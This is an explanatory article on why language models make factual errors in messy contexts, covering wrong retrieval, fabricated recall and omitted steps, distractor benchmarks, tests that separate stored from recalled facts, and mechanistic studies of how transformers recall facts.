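# How language models make errors in messy contexts: wrong memory retrieval, fabricated recall and omitted steps

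## What are the three errors, and what makes a context messy?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by producing text one piece at a time. A question that needs several facts or steps gives them several chances to go wrong. A model can use the wrong stored fact, make up a fact, or skip a step that the answer depends on. Accuracy also tends to fall when the text around the question is messy, for example with unrelated documents, old conversation, false statements or the model's own earlier mistakes.

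### How a language model produces an answer

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces a special marker that ends the answer. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, but in English most tokens correspond roughly to words.

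The *context* is all the text that goes into this calculation: the question, any accompanying instructions, documents or earlier conversation, and whatever the model has written so far. So a wrong date in the first line of an answer becomes part of the context for the second line.

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of the book. A transformer is a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. *Attention heads* in each layer copy information from earlier positions in the context to the current one. A head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so a sentence elsewhere in the context can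 affect the next word only through attention heads. The weights never reach exactly zero, so an unrelated sentence always gets some weight, however small.

At the top of the stack the model computes one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. A wrong token can therefore become more likely than the right one because the right token's logit falls, or because the wrong token's logit rises while the right one's stays the same.

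A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training on this scale consists mostly of predicting the next token and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" has learned a fact about literature. Facts held in the weights make up the model's *parametric memory*, as opposed to facts stated in its context. The model has to generate a fact from parametric memory each time, using both the weights and the current context, so it may produce the fact under one wording but not another.

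Many models also write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Users first obtained traces by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to produce them, using problems whose answers a program can check. A trace lets the model write down intermediate results, which may be wrong, and use them later.

### One question, three errors

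A bakery opened the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, then closed for two years during a war. How many years had it traded by 1950?

Work on the tower began in January 1887 and finished on 31 March 1889, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Construction of the Eiffel Tower*, so the right answer is 1950 − 1889 − 2 = 59. Because 1889 isn't in the question, the model has to supply it from parametric memory. This date is the *bridge fact* because it links the two halves of the question (which year, and how long since).

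*Wrong retrieval* means that the model has the needed fact stored but applies a different stored fact, or applies the right fact in the wrong place. For example, a model might use 1887, a true date about the right tower but the answer to a different question, and get 1950 − 1887 − 2 = 61. A model that took 1889 as the year the war closed the shop would also be making this error, because it would be using the right date in the wrong place.

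*Fabricated recall* means that the model presents a plausible but false fact as remembered, when it never reliably learned the correct one. The Eiffel Tower is probably too famous for this error, but suppose the question names a small-town water tower instead. The model never learned when that tower was completed, so it has no correct date to retrieve. It may still write "completed in 1904" and carry on to 44, in the same tone it would have used for 1889.

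An *omitted step* is an operation, check or intermediate fact that the answer needs but the model leaves out. For example, a model that has the right date but leaves out the closure calculates 1950 − 1889 = 61.

So the answer 61 has two quite different causes. Adding a third date to the calculation shows how much the final number leaves open:

| Year the model uses | Closure subtracted | Closure left out |
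|---|---|---|
| 1889 (tower completed) | 59 | 61 |
| 1887 (construction began) | 61 | 63 |
| 1931 (Empire State Building) | 17 | 19 |

The date in the 1931 row comes from the Empire State Building, which was completed on 1 May 1931, according to its official history. A sentence about the building near the question can lead the model to use 1931 in its calculation and answer 17. If the sentence only names the building and the model supplies the date itself, this is wrong retrieval in the full sense. If the sentence states the date, the model may simply have copied it from the context.

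Even a correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because two errors can cancel out. A model that mistakenly used 1891 and forgot the closure would also answer 59.

A researcher can't tell from the answer alone what produced a 61. Reading the reasoning trace step by step often helps. A line containing 1887 suggests that the model got the date wrong, and a trace that never mentions the war suggests that it didn't subtract the closure. A model that answers at once leaves no trace, so the researcher has to probe it, for example by asking for the completion date on its own or by repeating the bakery question with 1889 filled in. If the model still says 61 when it has the date, it probably skipped the subtraction; if it now says 59, it probably had the wrong date before. These results are evidence but not proof, because each probe is a new context, and the model may recall a fact there that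 it failed to recall the first time. Researchers who have the weights can also inspect the logits and the attention heads while the model works on the original question.

The same difficulty affects tests of single facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a wrong answer scores zero whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it. They call a fact *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when prompted with text like the passage it learned the fact from, and they test separately whether the model can answer questions about it. A gap in storage calls for more training data or a larger model, while a failure of recall may be fixed by later training or a longer reasoning trace.

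### Where "hallucination" fits in

Many researchers would call both the 1887 answer and the invented 1904 hallucinations, but the word has no settled meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping divisions, including a common one between false statements about the world and statements that depart from the text the model was given. *HAD* (2025) uses 11 fine-grained categories. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts some true statements as hallucinations because nothing in the training data supports them.

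Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose two narrower terms. An error is a "semantic illusion" if the model gives the correct answer under some rewording of the question with the same meaning, or after a change of instruction or sampling setting. The name refers to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. An error is a "confabulation" if none of these changes produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt.

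These two categories correspond only roughly to wrong retrieval and fabricated recall. If a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it under any of the wordings tried, the error would count as a confabulation. A semantic illusion shows that the model can answer correctly, but not whether another fact displaced the right answer, or which one. If the model forgot a closure but recalled it when someone reworded the question, that would also count as a semantic illusion. "Hallucination" is a broader term. Some authors use it for faulty reasoning as well and others do not, so a reported hallucination rate may or may not include omitted steps.

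### Kinds of messy context

A *distractor* is text in the context that is irrelevant to the correct answer. The simplest kind is random text, such as a paragraph about computers placed before the bakery question. Another kind is unrelated chat history, which can contain requests and answers of its own. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds using 11 existing sets of test questions. Each question had four versions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. A passage of this last kind is called a *hard distractor*, or a *hard negative* in some papers. Lee and colleagues filtered out added text that would have helped with the problem, which left 2,766 examples per version.

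The correct answer is the same in all four versions, so a lower score reflects the added text. The resemblance can make a large difference. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 9% of its average score with random documents and 38% with hard distractors.

Related but irrelevant detail also gets into a context without anyone adding it deliberately. A web search about the Eiffel Tower will return the dates of other towers, the year of a repainting and the number of visitors. Such detail can do harm, as with the Empire State Building, but it can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish" and related tokens. The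 added sentence didn't mention Argentina, but it made clear that the answer should be the name of a language.

Misleading passages contain a false claim that conflicts with the correct answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899. They may come from an unreliable web page, an outdated document or a user who misremembers.

The effect of length alone is harder to isolate. Engineers use the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as a context grows. But lengthening a context means adding text, so an experiment on length has to control for what that text contains.

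The model's own earlier mistakes can make a context messy even if the prompt was clean. Once a trace contains the mistaken line "the bakery opened in 1887", the model writes every later line with that date in its context, and correct arithmetic still gives the wrong answer, 61. The problem is worse for agents, models that plan over many steps and call tools such as search engines. Lee and colleagues attribute part of their agents' poor results under noise to partial conclusions that a distractor had distorted and that the agents then carried into later steps.

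### Why irrelevant and misleading text are separate problems

Papers often call text "irrelevant" if it lacks the information needed to answer the question. Niu and colleagues show that this label covers very different kinds of text. Suppose a model is asked which continent Greece is on. The sentence before the question could be an unrelated fact ("Messi is a football player"), a true answer to a similar question ("Japan is in Asia"), a false answer to the question itself ("Greece is in Asia"), or grammatical nonsense ("Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"). All four count as irrelevant because none contains the correct answer.

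Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, use a finer division into five kinds of context. They illustrate it with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and the change that each added sentence makes to the logit of "Berlin":

| Kind of context | Text placed before the prompt | Change in logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
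| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

This is a single prompt, so the exact sizes mean little, but the longer sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false sentence does. A drop of 2.3 cuts a token's odds roughly tenfold against any token whose logit stays the same. Irrelevant text differs from misleading text in more than strength, because the false sentence suggests another city, which fits the blank, whereas "computers" does not. Niu and colleagues also found, in five fairly small models, that a false statement raises the score of the word it mentions more than a true statement does. This finding may partly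 explain why counterfactual passages do the most damage, as the review of retrieval benchmarks in *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) reports.

Even "counterfactual" covers two situations. Niu and colleagues apply it to false statements about something the question doesn't ask about, such as a claim that bananas are green inside when the question is about mangoes. A model should disregard that claim, as it should disregard the text about computers. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, the false statement about Munich contradicts the answer itself, so the model has to choose between its context and its memory. Memory is not always the better choice. A user who pastes in this morning's news wants the model to prefer it to what it learned in training a year ago. A method that made models rely more on parametric memory would help with the sentence about Munich but make them worse at using the news.

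## How can missing knowledge be told apart from failed recall?

A model that invents a completion date for a small-town water tower has no correct date stored, while a model that answers 1887 for the Eiffel Tower probably also has the correct date, 1889, stored. Researchers can't look up a date in a model's weights as they would in a database, so they ask the model about the same fact in several ways and compare the answers. They use three such tests, which vary the prompt in different ways and can classify the same error differently.

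### Completing the original passage

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, built a benchmark called WikiProfile that measures storage and recall separately. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed another Scottish band, Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions test storage. The first gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks it to continue. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. Four more test recall, without the article. Two of these are *direct* questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are *reverse* questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. In each pair, the wording of one question is close to Wikipedia's and the other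 is more conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade g(q) of a question q is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that are only partly right or impossible to judge. The two definitions are then:

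- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two storage questions.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **all four** recall questions.

The models had to answer the storage questions without a reasoning trace, because with one they might work the name out from other facts. They answered the recall questions both with and without a trace. Four of the 13 models show the pattern, in percentages of all facts:

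| Model | Encoded | Of which: known without a trace | Known only with a trace | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models in the test encode 95–98% of the facts. But when they answer without a reasoning trace, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, despite having encoded them. Increasing a model's size improves storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma3, the share of facts that the model neither encodes nor knows falls from 85% to 23%, while the share that it encodes but never recalls rises from 13% to 32%.

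Rare facts are also more often encoded but not recalled than missing altogether. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encodes, it recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without a reasoning trace, a gap of 21 points. Even the rare facts come from subjects with a Wikipedia page, so WikiProfile can't show whether models encode more obscure facts. A date that appears only on one town's website may well be missing altogether.

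Reverse questions are harder than direct ones. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Earlier research called this the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is". In the multiple-choice versions the disadvantage disappears, and nine of the 13 models do better on the reverse questions. So the models can apparently recognise the link in both directions but have trouble producing it in one.

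The definition of "knows" is strict, because a fact doesn't count if GPT-5 fails any one of the four questions about it. By this definition, GPT-5 knows only about 65% of the facts it encodes. Someone who asks only direct questions can expect it to fail on about 17% of its encoded facts, rather than the 35% that don't meet the definition.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a similar gap between recognising and recalling. After further training on a specialised subject, a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so this comparison is weaker evidence than WikiProfile's, which tests the same fact in both formats.

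### Errors on facts the model has just answered correctly

An older test first establishes that a model can answer a question and then tries to make it fail. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues put trivia questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every question once with *greedy* decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and five times with random sampling. If none of the six answers was right, they labelled the error HK−, a hallucination without the knowledge. If all six were right, they counted the fact as known and asked again with an altered prompt. They labelled a wrong answer to the altered prompt HK+, a hallucination despite the knowledge. They left out questions that the model got right only some of the time.

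The mildest alteration to the prompt only asked for truthful answers, but it still made Llama-3.1-8B change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The harshest put three questions with false answers before the real question. Across all the alterations, the models got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong, and the false answers caused the most errors. The test for a known fact is much weaker here than in WikiProfile, because the model has to answer correctly with only one wording and in one direction.

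The two labels help predict which errors a prompt can repair. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", the models corrected 9–51% of the HK+ errors but at most 3.2% of the HK− errors. Some of this difference follows from the definition of an HK+ error. The model doesn't make that error under a plain prompt, so an instruction that counters the alteration to the prompt should help.

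In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They recorded the numbers inside a model as it answered questions and averaged them separately for right and wrong answers. They then added the difference between the averages to the output of 48 attention heads while the model worked on new questions. This technique, called *steering*, adds no facts to the context, so it should only help if the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK− errors. This gap supports the labels, but steering left about four-fifths of the HK+ errors uncorrected, so its failure to fix an error doesn't show that the fact is missing.

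In the same experiments, models of similar size failed on mostly different facts. On questions that two models could both answer, their sets of HK+ errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. Researchers therefore have to run the test separately for each model.

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether it lacks a fact or failed to recall it, because models can be confident in wrong answers even when they know the right ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied such errors, using the probability of the answer's first token as one measure of confidence. For each model they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the errors on known facts were above it. With Mistral-7B, about a fifth of these errors had a probability above 0.5, and in the version trained to follow instructions, about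 a fifth were above 0.9.

These confident errors recur across differently worded prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues put the same questions in two settings, a child's school project and a story about two students taking a test. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and its errors were about as confident as those of the 9-billion version. A low probability may still be a reason to check an answer, but a high probability doesn't show that the model has retrieved the right fact.

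### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues classify a wrong answer by testing whether any equivalent prompt corrects it. The alternatives they try are paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. If at least one alternative produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If none does, the error is *expressed uncertainty* when the output expresses doubt for at least one prompt, including the original, and *confabulation* when it never does.

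Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions were almost unchanged at 64%. Most of the confabulations therefore occurred on questions where the model would express uncertainty if given the option.

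About ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels. The labels they produce agree with those from all 30 paraphrases at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also checked that the paraphrases weren't revealing the answer, and found that, on average, the rewording hardly changed the probability that the correct answer would follow.

The labels also predict how well existing remedies work. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Those that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected on average 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations, still a lower rate than for semantic illusions. The lower rate is surprising if a confabulation is simply a missing fact,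 but Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often doesn't include the fact the model needs.

One objection is that this result is circular, because confabulations are defined as errors that persist when the prompt is reworded. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording. This is a fair answer, but confabulations may simply occur on harder questions, where any method would do worse.

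In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between the wording close to Wikipedia's and the conversational wording. Kim and colleagues found that a change of wording, instruction or sampling can correct most errors. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true. If the conversational wording helps the model recall 50 facts it had missed but makes it miss 50 others, the average stays the same. Kim and colleagues look only at questions the model first got wrong, so they count the gains and not the losses, and they give each question many more chances.

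### How the labels match wrong retrieval and fabricated recall

Semantic illusions correspond only roughly to wrong retrieval, and confabulations to fabricated recall. Comparing the three tests on four idealised cases shows where the match breaks down:

| What the model has stored | Encoded in WikiProfile? | Six-answer test | Rewording test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, which it recalls under most prompts but not this one | Yes | HK+ | Semantic illusion | Wrong retrieval, if another stored fact took its place |
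| The fact, which it recalls only inside the original passage | Yes | HK− | Confabulation | Wrong retrieval, if another stored fact took its place |
| Nothing reliable | No | HK− | Confabulation | Fabricated recall |
| A false version learned in training | No | HK− | Confabulation | Neither |

The six-answer test and the rewording test classify the second case as ignorance, whereas WikiProfile classifies it as failed recall. Some confabulations are therefore not fabricated recall, and their likely number depends on the model. Both studies tested Gemma 3 12B. On WikiProfile, it neither encoded nor knew 35% of the facts, and it encoded another 33% but could not recall them even with a trace. Both groups are large enough to matter, although the two studies used different questions.

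In the fourth case, the model repeats an error from its training data. It recalls accurately what it learned, so "fabricated" is the wrong word, but it doesn't have the correct fact. None of the three tests separates this case from the third case.

Even in the first case, a researcher has to show that the wrong answer is a stored fact about something else and not an invention, for instance by asking the model about pairs of similar scientists.

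### How the results depend on the prompts

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on one storage question. Adding storage questions could only raise that count, so, lucky guesses aside, the encoded rate is a lower bound on what the model has stored. A fact counts as known only if the model passes every recall question, so adding recall questions could only lower that count, and the measured rate is an upper bound on what the model knows. The gap between the encoded and known rates would therefore tend to widen with more questions of either kind, even if the model stayed the same. This makes the exact size of the gap less meaningful than differences between models, or between rare and popular facts, on the same questions.

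The choice of 0.5 as the threshold matters less. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other thresholds, and the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts even at 0.99.

Kim and colleagues point out that confabulation rates are upper bounds on inaccessible knowledge. One more paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. The labels stabilize at about ten paraphrases, but this only shows that more paraphrases of the same kind add little. A different kind of prompt, such as a Wikipedia passage, might still help the model recall the fact.

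Another check is to ask the same question in more than one language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about regional knowledge, in English and in the original language. Models could access some facts in only one of the two languages. An English-only test would wrongly count some of these facts as missing.

The result of the six-answer test depends on how the answers are sampled. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model may still give the correct answer with low probability when its greedy answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its samples, five samples will miss it 77% of the time. Simhi and colleagues also sampled at a *temperature* of 0.5, which doubles every logit before the softmax and so squares the odds between any two tokens. A correct token with odds of 1 to 3 against its rival drops to 1 to 9. This may partly explain why fewer than 6% of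 the questions in *HACK* had a mix of right and wrong answers. In their 2024 paper, however, Simhi and colleagues report that other temperatures and numbers of samples produced similar labels.

More sampling doesn't always help. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2025) in which models scored a correct answer above the incorrect ones but never produced it, even after extensive sampling.

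If *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) is right that models store facts separately for different task formats, WikiProfile has a deeper problem. A model could complete the passage about Love and Money from one stored copy of a fact but lack the copy it needs to answer questions. Calderon and colleagues would record this as a recall failure, although it is closer to a gap in storage. Their second storage test reduces this risk because it is in question form, but a fact can still count as encoded based on the passage completion alone.

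### Could a correct answer be a lucky guess?

Simhi and colleagues asked Mistral-7B which ocean the Java Trench belongs to. It answered "Indian Ocean" at first and "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt asked for truthful answers. There are only a few oceans, so a model that knew nothing about the trench would still guess right fairly often.

The rewording test is especially vulnerable to lucky guesses because one correct answer is enough for a failure to count as a semantic illusion. If a model is only guessing, and each guess has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% in ten attempts and 79% in thirty.

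The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that luck doesn't explain the typical case. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four paraphrases. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right, four or more correct answers would occur only about 6% of the time. But half of the semantic illusions were at or below the median, and guessing works much better on questions with few possible answers. If a model gets a question right on only one paraphrase in thirty, a lucky guess is enough to explain it. The check on the paraphrases doesn't help here, since it only rules out hints.

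WikiProfile is harder to pass by luck. A model guessing independently among four equally likely answers would get at least five out of eight right only about 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues also tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage. However, repeated guesses may not be independent. A model that associates trenches near Indonesia with the Indian Ocean will give the same answer eight times, and repeating the question can't distinguish this educated guess from a memory.

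A better control compares the correct answer with equally plausible wrong ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. It then does the same with wrong answers of the same type and prior probability. If the model is only completing likely names, it should complete the correct answer no more often than the wrong ones.

*INCLUDE-2.0* labels a question "knowledge-dark", meaning the knowledge is missing, only if the 23 models together score no better than chance on it in both English and the original language. A few lucky guesses therefore don't count as knowledge. But because the criterion applies to the models as a group, it can't show that any particular model lacks the fact.

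## Why does a wrong stored fact beat the right one?

A model that has stored both 1887 and 1889 as dates for the Eiffel Tower gives the wrong one if 1887 gets the higher logit. Researchers who have a model's weights can trace a fact from the question to the answer and see what raises the wrong answer's logit.

### From a name to an answer

Each transformer layer has attention heads and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each position separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which parts matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They first ran the model normally. They then ran it with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from predicting the answer, "Seattle". In a third run, they kept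 the noise but restored the original numbers at one position in one layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers carry them to the position where the model writes its answer.

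Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J:

1. Early MLPs *enrich* the last token of the subject's name with many facts about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the words that this token's numbers favour most include "football", "NFL" and "retired".
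2. Information about the *relation*, meaning what the sentence asks about the subject, reaches the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers extract the matching fact. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Enrichment has to cover many facts because the model reads from left to right. In "The Eiffel Tower was completed in", it processes the tower's name before the word "completed", so it can't yet select a date. Both 1887 and 1889 may be available when the attention heads start to extract one.

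The extraction is less selective than these steps suggest. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some attention heads respond to the Colosseum and raise the logits of "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group does both, and MLPs also raise the logits of many countries. "Italy" wins because the subject and the relation both raise its logit, although few of these components would pick it on their own.

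The heads that respond to the subject extract the same facts whatever the relation in the sentence. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". This does little harm, because "basketball" isn't a country and so the relation doesn't raise its logit too. A wrong answer is more likely to cause an error if it fits both the subject and the relation, as 1887 does. Suppose the tower's name adds 4 to the logit of 1887 and 3 to that of 1889, and the word "completed" adds 0.5 to 1889 alone. 1887 still finishes 0.5 ahead, even though the model has stored the right date.

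Later studies support the general outline but not all the details. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that causal tracing in four models found the same two sites, an early one in the MLPs and a late one in attention. Recall was more spread out in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single layer can recall facts by combining a head for the subject with a head for the relation. This supports the additive account, but only for a highly simplified model.

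The role of the MLPs varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the usual pattern in GPT and Llama models, where MLPs contribute more to recall than attention does. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. One of their tests did not show the Qwen result, and they confirmed it only by switching off the attention output completely. The four models they present in detail have just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

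Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that must process a subject before the model can recall a fact about it. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the other layers numbers from a prompt about Bill Gates and checked that the model still answered "German". Averaged over 2,000 facts per model, Llama 3.1 8B needed about five of its 32 layers and Qwen3 8B about seven of its 36. The layers in the set were not all consecutive in 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen. For about 80% of the facts, a second set of deeper layers was also enough.

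Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". It is unclear whether models use the second set of layers in normal operation. But if the information is this spread out, a wrong answer is unlikely to come from one faulty entry that engineers could find and correct.

### Where recall breaks down

Most of this work examined facts that the models recalled correctly. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied similar methods to errors in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024). They gave three models about 80,000 prompts and converted the MLP output at the end of the subject's name into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the correct answer scored in the top 1% in at least one layer, they took enrichment to have worked and attributed the error to extraction. Otherwise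 they attributed it to weak enrichment.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from weak enrichment | Errors from wrong extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

They then replaced the outputs of individual components to see which ones produced the errors. The results pointed to MLPs in the lower layers as the source of enrichment errors and attention heads in the upper layers as the source of extraction errors.

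Extraction errors look like wrong retrieval. The subject often has a stronger link to the wrong answer than to the right one, and the heads fail to separate the two. Enrichment errors tend to involve obscure subjects and sometimes produce nonsensical answers, which is closer to fabricated recall, although a model could also have stored the fact and failed to load it. (Whether it recognises the name as unfamiliar is a separate matter.)

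The 1% threshold is loose, however. For Llama-2 it includes 320 tokens, and "Italian" could be among them only because the subject's name looks Italian. Some of the errors attributed to extraction may therefore involve facts the model never stored, so 78% is probably too high an estimate of wrong retrieval in Llama-2.

### How associations compete

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain the stronger links by what a model has seen together in training. Their unit is the *subsequence*, a set of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. They measure the association between a subsequence s in the input and a piece of text o in the output as:

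Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output) ]

If a name turns up in 2% of all outputs but in 8% of those where the input contains s, then Ψ is log 4, or about 1.4. If the subsequences act independently, their effects add up:

log P(o | input) = log P(o) + Σ_s Ψ(o, s)

When the right and wrong answers are equally common overall, the model is more likely to give the one with the larger sum. Subsequences overlap, so they can't be exactly independent, and Sun and colleagues present the formula as an intuitive picture of hallucination.

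They give the example of a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The intended answer is Elvis Crespo, but "successful singer" and "El" are more strongly associated with Elton John, who wasn't born in New York. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely because he wrote songs for the film, although this detail isn't evidence that he is the singer. Unrelated text can introduce competing answers in the same way.

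Sun and colleagues also derive a reason why common associations come to dominate. In a simplified transformer, the size of the training update for an association has an upper limit proportional to

(frequency of s in the training data) × (gap between the predicted and actual probability of the next token).

A rare association therefore gets only a weak correction even when the model's prediction is far off.

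To find the subsequence behind a particular error, the researchers made 512 variants of the prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones, then searched for the tokens whose presence best predicted the wrong answer. To test these tokens, they placed them in new text, some of it random, and counted how often the same wrong answer came back. When they kept half of the original prompt's tokens, the wrong answer came back 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% when the tokens were chosen by the best standard method of finding influential tokens. For the smaller Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

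The rate varied widely around these averages. For Llama, it was 87% on one set of numerical questions but 19% on questions with false premises. In one case, GPT-4o was given only the web address of a research paper and described a different, very famous paper about a method called Adam. Fragments of the address produced the same error even when the surrounding text was about a cat in an enchanted garden.

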